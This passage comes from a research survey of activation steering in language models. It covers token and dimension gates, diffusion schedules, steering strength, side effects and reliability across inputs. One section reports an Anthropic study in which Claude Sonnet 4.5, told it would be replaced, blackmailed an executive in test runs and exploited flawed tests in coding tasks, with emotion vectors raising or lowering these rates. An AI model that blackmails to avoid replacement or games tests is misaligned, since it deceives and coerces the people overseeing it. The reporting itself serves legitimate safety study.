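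Most of this advantage comes from reading the current state. The researchers tested the components of CLABS separately on Gemma, with toxicity as the target and half the tokens steered. Steering with a constant probability lowered the score by 0.12, the running average alone by 0.15, the current shortfall alone by 0.21, and the two together by 0.24. Adding the running average to the current shortfall therefore gained 0.03, and the standard deviation of each result was about 0.02. The coin-flip paper had reported a reduction of 0.237 for random gates on the same model, target and budget, about twice the 0.12 found here. The two papers' runs differed in text length, in where the vector entered the layer and in the source texts, so their absolute scores are not comparable.

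To measure side effects, the researchers had the steered models follow 200 ordinary instructions. The table gives perplexity. In the three gated columns, half the tokens were steered.

| Model and target | Unsteered | CLABS | CFP | Coin flips | Full steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, less toxicity | 23.0 | 23.9 | 24.5 | 30.2 | 41.2 |
| Gemma, more fear | 23.0 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 33.1 | 48.6 |
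| Llama, less toxicity | 21.4 | 22.3 | 22.8 | 27.8 | 36.9 |
| Llama, more sadness | 21.4 | 23.6 | 24.6 | 30.2 | 40.3 |

Full steering raised perplexity by 70 to 110 per cent, while CLABS raised it by 4 to 10 per cent. Perplexity is a poor measure of fluency, but the diversity scores showed the same pattern. When Gemma was steered away from toxicity, Distinct-2 fell from 0.91 to 0.68 under full steering but only to 0.90 under CLABS. The choice of tokens mattered even at a budget of 0.8, where perplexity was 26.5 when CLABS chose them and 39.9 when they were chosen at random. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from steering states that already point in the desired direction. Full steering again used the same α as the gates, so part of its disadvantage is that it applies more steering overall.

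Both papers come from one group and rely on two models and the same pair of classifiers, with no human readers. The emotion classifier also helped select the texts for the follow-up's fear and sadness vectors, which favours whatever that classifier recognises. Two language-model judges chose Gemma's answers with CLABS over its unsteered ones more often when the target was less toxicity (56 per cent of comparisons at half budget), but not when it was more fear (45 and 46 per cent). Neither paper tested topic or plain positive and negative sentiment.

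CFP's rule can also steer factual passages while skipping those that already express the target sentiment. In "We had booked for 7.30 and the pasta was superb", the state at "7.30" is probably less positive than the one at "superb", so a CFP gate for positive sentiment would steer the state at "7.30" instead. This makes sense for shifting a whole text, because neutral passages have the most room to change, but it is the wrong choice for an editor who wants to keep the facts unchanged.

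### Conditions and backtracking

Other gates have no set limit and open only when they detect a condition. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) combined a vector that makes a model refuse requests with a second vector that detects the condition. Without the second vector, steering made models refuse every instruction. Once the condition is met, the method adds the refusal vector at every later step. A similar gate for sentiment could make restaurant reviews more positive and leave news reports alone, but it would still steer every token of a review. The paper also warns that the results are highly sensitive to the settings.

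A gate can also apply the steering vector at partial strength. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called DSAS, which multiplies the vector by a number between 0 and 1 that a probe computes from the current hidden state. The stronger the signs of the unwanted attribute, the more strongly DSAS steers.

A probe may recognise a complaint only after the model has written "rude". FASB, a method that Gan and colleagues proposed in 2025, deals with late detection by backtracking. According to *Right Token, Right Time*, it tracks the hidden states during generation, decides whether and how strongly to steer, and regenerates earlier tokens where steering turns out to be necessary. This means generating some tokens twice, and the replacements still come from the steered model's own probabilities.

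### Selecting dimensions

A steering vector normally changes every entry of the hidden state. In a method called AUSteer, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, change at most 100 entries across the model. Their starting point is that a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and the result is a weighted sum of the matrix's columns:

Wx = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢ

Changing the single number xᵢ therefore strengthens or weakens one column wᵢ, and different columns favour different output words.

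To find useful entries, the researchers run pairs of good and bad answers through the model and count how often xᵢ is higher for the good one. If rᵢ is the share of pairs that agree on the more common direction, they keep the entries with the largest rᵢ and rescale each of them:

xᵢ′ = (1 ± αrᵢ)xᵢ

The sign is plus for entries that are usually higher in good answers and minus for the others. With α = 0.5 and agreement in 90 per cent of pairs, the method multiplies an entry by 1.45 or by 0.55. Multiplying adapts the change to each input, but unlike addition, it can move an entry in the wrong direction. If an entry is always negative but closer to zero in good answers, multiplying it by 1.45 moves it further below zero, toward its values in bad answers.

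Steering different entries of the same attention head can have opposite effects. In one experiment, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 70.5 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly without steering. SADI, an earlier method, raised this to 73.7 per cent by steering all 128 entries of one head. Changing only entry 84 of that head raised it to 74.5 per cent, while changing other entries made the model worse. In Feng and colleagues' printed example, entry 84 makes "yes" more likely and "no" less likely, and the right answer is "yes", so it is unclear from the example whether the entry helps the model find the answer or only favours "yes".

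AUSteer's better version beat SADI's average accuracy on five reasoning and mathematics tasks by about 1.9 points on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B and by 2.4 on Qwen3-8B. On Gemma, steering the selected entries gave 84.0 per cent, compared with 79.1 for randomly chosen entries and 78.2 without steering. In open-ended tests of detoxification and human-preferred answers, three annotators rated how well the text met its goal, and AUSteer scored 0.2 points higher than SADI on a five-point scale in each model. None of the tasks tested control of sentiment or topic, and AUSteer acts at every token.

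Dimension and token gates can work together. Fereidouni and colleagues add two filters to a token gate g:

h′ₜ = hₜ + α g(hₜ) (m ⊙ nₜ ⊙ v)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and m and nₜ are lists of zeros and ones. The list m is fixed and keeps only entries that reliably separate texts with the unwanted attribute from texts without it. For each entry, the researchers calculate the probability that a random text with the attribute has a higher value than a random text without it. With 700 examples of each kind, they keep the entry only if this probability is outside the range of roughly 0.39 to 0.61. The list nₜ changes at every token. The researchers fit a bell curve to each entry's values in each kind of text, and they leave the entry unchanged if its current value fits the curve for the desired kind better.

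Without steering, 6.52 per cent of Gemma-3-4B's continuations were toxic. DSAS lowered this to 3.52 per cent, and DSAS with both filters lowered it to 0.48 per cent, in settings that kept the loss of general ability within a fixed limit. The researchers also tried to remove seven concepts, including football and church. This is the closest to a test of topic control among the tests of gates on left-to-right models described here. Conditional steering lowered the concept scores to 65 per cent of their original level, and adding the filters lowered them to 49 per cent. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the filters lowered the figure only from 67 to 61 per cent.

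### Steering discrete diffusion models

Discrete diffusion language models start from a masked or scrambled sequence and refine all positions in parallel over dozens or hundreds of steps, instead of writing from left to right. A gate for such a model can therefore choose which steps to steer instead of which tokens. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) uses SAE features to track when sentiment, topic and style each emerge in four of these models, which have 124 million to 8 billion parameters.

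The models formed these attributes at very different points in the denoising process. In MDLM, one of the small models, topic was half formed after 2 per cent of the steps and sentiment after 23 per cent. In LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters, about 72 per cent of the growth in sentiment features occurred in the first eighth of the process, while topic and style developed more gradually. In DREAM, which has 7 billion, all three attributes emerged in the last quarter.

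Much of a constant push therefore comes before an attribute has begun to form or after it has settled. Suppose a push of strength αₜ at step t raises the attribute by sₜαₜ and lowers quality by ½cₜαₜ². Making αₜ proportional to sₜ/cₜ then achieves a given total increase with the least loss of quality. If pushes worked in only one-eighth of the steps but lowered quality equally in all of them, this schedule would shift the attribute √8, or about 2.8, times as far as a constant push for the same total loss of quality. Since sₜ and cₜ cannot be observed directly, Zhou and colleagues set the strength in each block of steps according to how much the attribute's features normally grow there.

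In MDLM, averaged over the three attributes, the constant and adaptive schedules reached almost the same classifier confidence (89.5 and 89.1 per cent), but perplexity was 86.3 under the constant schedule and 59.7 under the adaptive one, compared with 46.0 without steering. Across models and tasks, the adaptive schedule gave better quality in 82.2 per cent of comparisons at equal confidence, but higher confidence in only 46.7 per cent at equal quality. It therefore mainly reduced damage to the text, with little sign of stronger control. It also disturbed the other attributes less. DREAM was an exception when the researchers steered several attributes at once, as judged fluency was lower under the adaptive schedule (1.34 out of 5) than under the constant one (1.69).

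The schedule determines when to steer the model, and the scores measure finished texts. A diffusion model could in principle let an operator steer the last sentence before the first is final, but Zhou and colleagues did not test control over parts of a text.

### What a gate can choose

The results support placement, one of the three abilities that make up token-level precision, at least in the limited sense that steering helps more at some tokens or steps than at others. They do not show control over the resulting word. Given the preceding tokens, a gate can only switch between the model's own probabilities for the next token and the steered ones. The earlier example of "The food was not" shows this limit.

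| Next word | Gate closed | Gate open | Exact rule for a positive review |
|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| bland | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| served | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Closing the gate after "not" prevents the vector from promoting "not delicious". But whether the gate is open or closed, the probability of "bland" is at most 0.30, and greedy decoding picks "served" or "delicious" instead. A gate that could also reverse the vector would raise the probability of "bland" to 0.62, but it would first have to recognise the negation. It also could not favour "bland" over an equally negative word such as "tasteless", because a gate supplies only one bit of information per token and picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits.

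Selecting dimensions gives more choice over which words to promote, because each dimension favours its own set of words, though that set is fixed. Feng and colleagues found that as they strengthened a single dimension, the output approached a distribution characteristic of that dimension.

In the printed samples, changing the gate changed the object of the fear, though no one chose what that object would be. After "Keep in mind this", Eshraghi and colleagues' fear vector produced a story about bears on a hiking trail when they steered every token, and a post about catching COVID when they steered a random half. The classifier gave both a fear probability of 0.98. In the follow-up, the opening "Let's be friends!!" led to text about public speaking when they used CLABS. Coin flips produced text about a girl who sleeps with the light on, and full steering produced text about ghosts and dying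 alone.

Scores for whole texts cannot measure word choice. A direct test would use sentences in which an editor has marked one word to change, supplied its replacement, and marked the words that must stay. In "The soup was good but the waiter was slow", the editor might replace "slow" with "glacial". Researchers would feed the model the original sentence up to each token and record the next-token probabilities with and without gated steering. They could then measure how much of the total change falls at the marked word, how much probability the replacement gains compared with other negative words, and how much the protected words lose.

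The test should include coin flips, CFP, CLABS and an ideal gate that opens only where the model predicts the marked word. If even the ideal gate raised "glacial" no more than "rude" or "careless", a better rule for choosing tokens could not provide the missing control over words.

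## Steering strength, text quality and side effects

The result depends heavily on the steering strength α, whichever tokens a researcher steers. As α rises from zero, the text usually changes little at first. In a middle range, the attribute becomes stronger and the text stays readable. Beyond that range, the text starts to become repetitive or stops making sense.

Much of this curve follows from the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, in which each token z has a score M(z) that is high for words that suit the attribute. The probability of z changes with α at the rate

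dp(z)/dα = p(z) · (M(z) − M̄)

where M̄ is the average of M over all possible tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability while its M is above the average and loses probability once the average has overtaken it. The average rises with α, so a mildly positive word can gain at first and later lose out to more extreme ones. In the invented example below, three words can follow "The soup was", and the table gives their probabilities as percentages.

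| α | served (M = 0) | good (M = 1) | heavenly (M = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 39 | 1 |
| 1 | 35 | 61 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 63 | 32 |
| 5 | 0 | 21 | 79 |

Greedy decoding picks "served" until α reaches 0.43, so weaker steering has no visible effect. It picks "good" from 0.43 to 3.66 and "heavenly" above that. Because this kind of vector favours the same words after every opening, a model steered at α = 5 would describe nearly everything as "heavenly". More generally, Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe the useful range of α as the one where the probabilities of unrelated words start to fall while those of words for the target concept are still rising.

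Past the usable range, the attribute itself can weaken. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tests steering on deception in role-play. With one of the steering vectors, a judge's score for the behaviour rose from 6.71 without steering to 7.33 at a strength of 0.5. At a strength of 2, it was back at 6.71, and coherence had fallen from 6.25 to 4.12. A strength of −2 should have reduced the behaviour, but the behaviour score rose to 7.96 while coherence fell to 2.96, and scores for text that barely makes sense are hard to interpret.

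### Strength relative to the hidden state

By Laurent and colleagues' measurements, a shift of length 10 would be 40 per cent of a typical hidden state in Llama-3.2-3B and less than 0.1 per cent in Gemma-3-4B. Lengths also vary between the layers of one model. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) deals with this by making α a fraction of the current state's own length:

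h′ = h + α‖h‖v̂

where ‖h‖ is the length of h and v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length one. If v̂ is at right angles to h, a strength of 0.1 turns the state by about 6 degrees and lengthens it by 0.5 per cent. A strength of 1 turns it by 45 degrees and lengthens it by 41 per cent. Some methods rotate the hidden state or blend it with a modified copy instead of adding a vector, and their settings have no direct equivalent on this scale.

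Another natural unit for steering strength is the distance between the average negative example and the average positive one. If v is an unscaled difference of means, α = 1 moves a hidden state by this distance. A neutral state halfway between the two averages reaches the positive average at α = 0.5. At α = 2 it ends up one and a half times this distance beyond the positive average, probably further than most of the positive examples.

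### Why strong steering damages text

The usual explanation is that training prepares a model's later layers for only a limited range of hidden states, and adding a large steering vector pushes the state outside that range. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes ordinary hidden states as lying close to a curved surface, or manifold. A steering vector moves the state in a straight line, so a large enough vector takes it off the surface, and the later layers then turn it into text less reliably. The paper assumes this and does not specify the surface's shape.

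*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gives more direct evidence. The researchers asked a model questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, and fitted a surface to its hidden states. Moving a state along the surface changed the model's answers smoothly and in order, while moving it in a straight line led to output probabilities far from any the model produces without intervention. Such a path is easy to check for days of the week because they have a fixed order, but it is unclear whether sentiment has an equally clear path.

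One possible remedy is to restore the hidden state to its original length after adding the vector. Eshraghi and colleagues did this and also made the model less likely to reuse earlier tokens. Together, the two measures reduced perplexity from roughly 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third, but the comparison does not separate their effects. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) casts doubt on length as the main cause. Two methods that preserved the hidden state's length differed in how well they preserved text quality, so the direction of the altered state matters as well as its length. At high strength, strictly preserving length sometimes led to higher perplexity and a greater loss of general knowledge than a variant without that restriction.

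Some of the damage can occur without unusual hidden states. In the soup example, "heavenly" comes to dominate through arithmetic alone, as there are no later layers to disrupt. The manifold account is more useful for explaining text that loses its grammar or its connection to the prompt.

### Steering summaries

Braun and colleagues tested how steering strength affects sentiment and topic in ordinary writing. They used 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models summarised messenger-style conversations from SAMSum in one sentence, news articles from NEWTS in three, and scientific papers averaging about 6,000 tokens in ten sentences. Most settings used 250 documents.

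For sentiment, toxicity and readability, the researchers built each vector from 100 contrasting pairs that Claude 3 Sonnet wrote across 20 subject areas. Using more pairs hardly changed the direction. For each of 50 news topics, they contrasted the topic's description with those of the other 49. They added the unscaled difference of means at strengths from −5 to 5. To measure text quality, they calculated perplexity and repetition, and compared the news summaries with human-written ones for overlap in wording and meaning.

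In Llama 8B, average sentiment rose steadily with steering strength. Topic scores changed slightly at strengths between −1 and 1, and more clearly beyond that range until the collapse at 5. Toxicity hardly changed below a strength of 2, which Braun and colleagues attribute to the models' safety training.

To check their automatic measures, they had GPT-5-mini rate 250 summaries at each of several steering strengths on a scale from 0 to 1. In this test, positive steering was meant to simplify the language and negative steering to make it more complex.

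| Strength | Faithful to the source | Fluent | Simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| −1.5 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

Nearly all the useful change happened between steering strengths of −1 and 0.5. Going from −1 to −2 lowered simplicity by only 0.11 but cut fluency by more than half. At positive strengths, simplicity reached its maximum at 0.5, and stronger steering only did harm.

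Braun and colleagues conclude that quality falls substantially in all models at strengths beyond 2 in either direction. The limit may be lower for readability, since the judge's fluency ratings had already dropped by more than a quarter at a strength of 1.5. The limit also depends on the attribute. In Llama 8B, steering for sentiment left the overlap with human summaries stable between −1.5 and 1.5, but steering for toxicity reduced it sharply above 1.

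As steering strength increased, the models first invented facts that suited the attribute, and repetition set in only at higher strengths. One news article was about the airline Finnair, which had denied flying over Ukraine and then had to correct itself. Without steering, Llama 1B wrote that people had criticised the airline on social media. At a sentiment strength of 1.5, it wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". The false sentence is fluent, so neither perplexity nor a count of repeated words would flag it. Such inventions were more common with sentiment than with readability, as one would expect, because making a text more positive often means changing the events it describes.

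Larger models kept their summaries coherent and faithful at steering strengths that ruined smaller models' summaries. Braun and colleagues think the extra layers may absorb the intervention. At strengths of −1 and 1, Qwen 32B changed the mood of its summary of a conversation about homework but kept the page and exercise numbers. However, when steered toward positive sentiment, it also turned what the unsteered summary called a "toxic work environment" into "work frustrations". Automatic measures are likely to miss small factual changes like this.

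### Steering and prompting together

The same study compared steering to written instructions, such as a request to emphasise positive outcomes. The table gives average scores for Llama 1B on news articles. Sentiment scores run from −1 to 1, and higher topic scores mean a closer focus on the target topic.

| Intervention | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Steering at −2 | −0.55 | 0.02 |
| Steering at −1 | −0.30 | 0.10 |
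| Prompt against the attribute | −0.30 | 0.13 |
| Neutral prompt | −0.08 | 0.14 |
| Prompt for the attribute | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Steering at 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Steering at 2 | 0.79 | 0.25 |

For sentiment, steering at a strength of 1 or −1 was about as effective as a prompt. Steering at 2 was far more effective, but its usefulness is limited because text quality starts to break down at about that strength. Prompts barely affected quality and improved more with model size. In the larger models, they worked about as well as steering.

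Combining steering with prompting gave the strongest control. In Gemma 12B, a steering strength of 0.5 with a matching prompt shifted average sentiment by about 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for a similar shift. The steering vector probably caused only part of the combined shift, because Braun and colleagues also changed the prompt, using an encouraging one at every positive strength, a neutral one at zero and a discouraging one at every negative strength. Beyond a strength of 1, the combination damaged topic-focused summaries more than steering alone did. They recommend the combination at moderate strengths, where it had the best balance of control and quality.

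They also tried a gate that skipped any token whose hidden state already lay beyond the average positive example. In Gemma 4B at a strength of 1, this gate reduced the damage but also weakened control, whereas other gates, such as CLABS, kept perplexity close to normal and preserved most of the effect. The whole study relied on automatic scores. Its layers were chosen by rule of thumb, so a careful search might widen the usable range.

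A small experiment from early 2025 produced less favourable results for the combination. It tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that takes a request such as "be funny" and adjusts several SAE features at once. The tool generates examples with and without the requested behaviour, looks for features that distinguish them, and optimises the value of each. The experiment used 30 prompts for each of ten goals on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the outputs for behaviour and coherence from 1 to 5.

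Auto Steer alone lowered coherence by about 0.6 points and changed behaviour less than adding the request to the prompt. Using both changed behaviour the most, by about 0.4 points more, but still reduced coherence. When steered to be creative, a model began a story about a magical forest with "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas creative spark ideas". It was repeating words about creativity, much as Taimeskhanov and colleagues found words about comedy when they steered strongly for humour. In the larger model, letting another language model choose three features from a list of ten gave better scores than Auto Steer for both behaviour and coherence.

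The two results on combining methods may differ because Braun and colleagues tested a range of strengths and could pick a moderate one, whereas Auto Steer chose its settings automatically, and these may have been too strong. The Auto Steer experiment also took a week, used a single judge, and tested a tool that Goodfire has since updated.

### Attributes nobody meant to change

A side effect is an unintended change in an attribute, such as a change in length or the appearance of fabricated facts in a positive summary. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one of three methods for making answers more compassionate increased their length from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strength. The other two methods produced answers no longer than those of a model prompted to be compassionate, so compassion did not require the extra length.

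Braun and colleagues found few side effects among the four attributes they measured. Steering for sentiment left topic, readability and toxicity almost unchanged until text quality collapsed. Steering for toxicity made summaries more negative, but steering toward negative sentiment did not make them toxic. This asymmetry makes sense because insults are nearly always negative, while most bad news contains no insults.

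Tests of a wider set of behaviours are less reassuring. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested nine areas of behaviour in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B using *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark of 18 datasets previously called SteeringControl. They applied five steering methods that differ in how they find a direction and in whether they add it to the hidden states or remove it. The targets were refusal of harmful requests (which they suppressed), unsupported or contradictory claims, and social bias. After steering for one target, they tested the model on all the other behaviours.

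They defined two scores. If y is the original score on a dataset, from 0 to 1, and y′ the score after steering, then

effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y) over the target datasets

entanglement = √( average of (y′ − y)² over all other datasets )

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved, so a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 on a score with a maximum of 1 counts as 0.5. Entanglement measures side effects as the root-mean-square change in unrelated scores. Squaring gives large changes extra weight and makes an unintended improvement count as much as an equal loss, so the two don't cancel. If steering raises one unrelated score by 3 points, lowers another by 4 and leaves a third unchanged, the entanglement is about 2.9 points, although the average change is only −0.3.

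Moral and political judgements were among the most affected, as were social behaviours such as flattery and attempts to prolong a conversation. Their entanglement exceeded 10 per cent in Llama and reached about 5 per cent in the other two models, while entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2 per cent in every case. These figures are averages, and some individual changes were much larger, with social behaviours deteriorating by as much as 76 per cent. Steering Gemma to contradict its source texts less often made it agree more with left-leaning opinions, while steering Llama towards the same goal made it agree more with right-leaning ones.

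Stronger steering contributes to these side effects. In the standard setting, Siu and colleagues rejected any combination of layer and strength that changed next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering for refusal or unsupported claims became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. A gate that steered only when the prompt resembled the target condition recovered much of the loss. It failed for social bias because those prompts were too similar to ordinary instructions, so steering was applied when it should not have been.

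None of these targets was sentiment or topic, so the percentages do not carry over to steering those attributes. Steering for style can still weaken a model's safety behaviour. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found this effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a vector for concise answers. Braun and colleagues could not have detected such a change because they measured only properties of summaries, not how the models handled other requests.

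### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Nearly all evidence on steering comes from open models. An exception is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic researchers studied the company's own large commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy" or "desperate". The researchers averaged the hidden states for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text from the result, to reduce accidental differences between the stories. They gave steering strength as a fraction of the average hidden-state length at the steered layer.

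In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers steered only the tokens that named some of them. They summarised the choices as Elo ratings, which rank items by the results of pairwise comparisons. At a strength of 0.5, the "blissful" vector raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model chose an activity over a given alternative half the time without steering, it would choose that activity about 77 per cent of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15 per cent with the "hostile" vector.

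Much weaker steering changed the model's decisions in a test where it played an email assistant. The assistant learned that the company was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Without steering, the model used blackmail in 22 per cent of runs across a set of such scenarios. At a strength of 0.05, the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72 per cent and the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary of the research, this test used an early, unreleased version of the model, and the released version rarely behaves this way.

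Stronger steering did not always produce more of the same behaviour. With the "angry" vector, blackmail was most frequent at a strength of about 0.025 and then declined. At 0.1, the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with. Braun and colleagues' summaries collapsed at high strength, but this model still wrote understandable messages and had switched to a different angry act. A simple scale from negative to positive did not explain the results either, since the "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail.

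Steering can also change a model's behaviour in ways that the tone of its text doesn't show. Sofroniew and colleagues gave a model programming tasks that it could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. It did so in about 5 per cent of runs when they steered against desperation at a strength of 0.1, and in about 70 per cent when they steered toward it. In one run steered toward desperation, the reasoning showed no sign of emotion. Steering against calm also increased cheating, but the model then wrote outbursts in capital letters. A sentiment classifier might have detected the steering against calm but missed the steering toward desperation.

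Steering a model toward a warmer tone can also change the substance of its advice. The "happy", "loving" and "calm" vectors all made the model more likely to endorse doubtful claims, and steering against them made it harsher. When a user claimed to paint future events, the unsteered model suggested it was a coincidence and proposed a test. With the "loving" vector at strength 0.1, the model called the paintings a gift.

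It is less certain that these vectors represent emotions. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the method cannot separate an emotion from the situations that usually cause it, because each story contains both. A "desperate" vector might partly represent having few options left, which would also explain why it changes decisions. If so, the measured effects of steering would still be valid, but it would be harder to predict a vector's effects in new situations from its name.

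Outside researchers cannot repeat the steering experiments on Claude because its weights are not public. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, had Claude write 205,200 new stories and used them to extract 171 emotion vectors from an open model. The vectors' positions on a scale from unpleasant to pleasant correlated with human ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in the original study. The match for emotional intensity appeared only in late layers and with the full set of emotions, so Hollowell did not count it as replicated. At least 52 per cent of the vectors gave their highest reading on tokens with no emotional content. When a text contained the word for the emotion, the highest reading fell on that word only 6.1 per cent of the time.

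## How reliably a steering vector works across inputs, attributes and models

Suppose one steering vector raises the sentiment scores of six restaurant reviews by 0.4 each and lowers those of three others by 0.2, while a second vector raises all nine scores by 0.2. Both raise the average score by 0.2, so they are equally good for someone who steers thousands of reviews and cares only about their overall sentiment. But someone who uses the first vector to make one particular review more positive has a one-in-three chance of making it more negative.

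Most studies of steering report a vector's average effect, which can be the same for two vectors that differ in how consistently they work across inputs. To measure reliability, researchers have to record the effect on each input separately.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured how reliably steering vectors work across inputs in 40 datasets, and say they were the first to do so. Most of the datasets contain questions that a language model wrote to test an assistant's attitudes, such as whether it would agree to a change in its goals. Each question has two possible answers, labelled A and B or Yes and No. They built the vectors with Contrastive Activation Addition and added them at the last token in one layer of Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat.

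They scored each input by the difference between two logits:

m = logit of the wanted answer − logit of the other answer

They calculated m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope is positive when steering works as intended and negative when it has the opposite effect. Random sampling cannot explain the reversals, because the score comes directly from the logits. But a reversal need not change the model's answer. If m falls from 3 to 2.5, the wanted answer's share of the two options' combined probability falls from 95 to 92 per cent.

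Every dataset contained some inputs with negative slopes, and in several they made up almost half of the inputs. The slopes clustered around one value where steering worked well, but where it worked badly they often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero.

One cause was whether the wanted answer was labelled A or B. On questions about accepting new goals, the vector worked better when the wanted answer was B, while on questions about the model's awareness of being a language model, it worked better when the answer was A. An invented example shows how this could produce two clusters. If a vector raises m by 1 through its effect on the behaviour and also shifts m by 1.5 in favour of B, m rises by 2.5 when the wanted answer is B and falls by 0.5 when it is A. With equal numbers of each, the average effect is +1 even though m falls on half the inputs.

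Tan and colleagues had already balanced the labels in the training data, which should cancel such a difference when the examples are averaged. The bias remained, so balancing is not always enough. In some datasets the labels explained much of the variation between inputs, but in others most of it was unexplained.

### Seven ways to build the vector

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better training prompts would make steering vectors more reliable. This study, which is separate from Braun's work on summaries, used only Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind, with 250 training examples and 500 test questions per dataset.

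The researchers varied three components of the training prompts: a prefilled answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Including or omitting each component gives eight combinations. Seven are usable, because the positive and negative prompts would be identical if all three components were omitted.

All seven prompt types produced vectors with a positive average effect, and none was clearly best. Depending on the prompt type, 29 to 43 per cent of test inputs moved the wrong way. This share varied much more between datasets, from 3 to 50 per cent. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), analyses the same experiments at greater length. It reports that 9.5 to 22.5 per cent of inputs moved the wrong way in the six datasets that responded best. In the six that responded worst, about half did, and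 some prompt types had a negative average effect.

Vectors built for the same behaviour from different prompt types could point in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. They still tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. They agreed much less on individual inputs, where vectors built from worked examples alone often correlated negatively with the others. How a vector is built therefore seems to affect which inputs steering fails on more than how many it fails on.

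Braun concludes that better training data probably cannot solve the problem, because the problem lies in how the model represents the behaviour. The experiment does not fully support this conclusion, since it changed the prompts around the questions but not the questions themselves. A more varied or more carefully written set of questions might still produce a better vector.

### Predicting reliability from the training examples

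Two measurements on the training examples helped to predict which datasets would steer well. The first is how closely the individual examples agree with their average. If δᵢ is the difference between the hidden states for the wanted and unwanted answers in pair i, agreement is the average, over all pairs, of its cosine similarity to the steering vector v:

cos(δᵢ, v) = (δᵢ · v) / (‖δᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity does not depend on the vectors' magnitudes. In the earlier invented example with entries for sentiment, food and length, the differences (2, 1, 1) and (2, −1, 1) each have a cosine similarity of about 0.91 with their average, (2, 0, 1).

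Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer reversals. This makes sense because differences that point in conflicting directions largely cancel when averaged, and the resulting vector v represents few of them well. Braun found that a typical difference was about twice as long as v in the datasets that steered best, and more than four times as long in those that steered worst. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length L, their average cosine with v would be ‖v‖/L. These ratios would then correspond to cosines of roughly 0.5 and less than 0.25, so even the vectors that steered best align only loosely with the differences used to compute them.

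In Du and colleagues' data, the share of a typical difference between positive and negative versions of a text that lay along the common sentiment direction corresponds to a cosine of about 0.41 to 0.55. That would place sentiment near the better end of Braun's range, but the comparison is only suggestive because Du and colleagues studied other models and compared whole texts.

Adding more examples makes the average more stable, but it doesn't bring the directions of the individual examples closer together. With 150 pairs, most of Braun's vectors already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs. The experiments used 250 pairs, and steering still had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of test inputs.

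The second predictor is how well the hidden states for the two answers separate along the steering direction. Braun and colleagues projected all the states onto the line through the two averages and calculated

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages on that line and σ₊ and σ₋ measure the spread around them. If the averages are 2 apart and each spread is 0.5, d′ is 4. For bell-shaped distributions, a cut-off halfway between the averages would then misclassify about 2 per cent of states. If each spread is 2, d′ is 1 and the cut-off misclassifies about 31 per cent.

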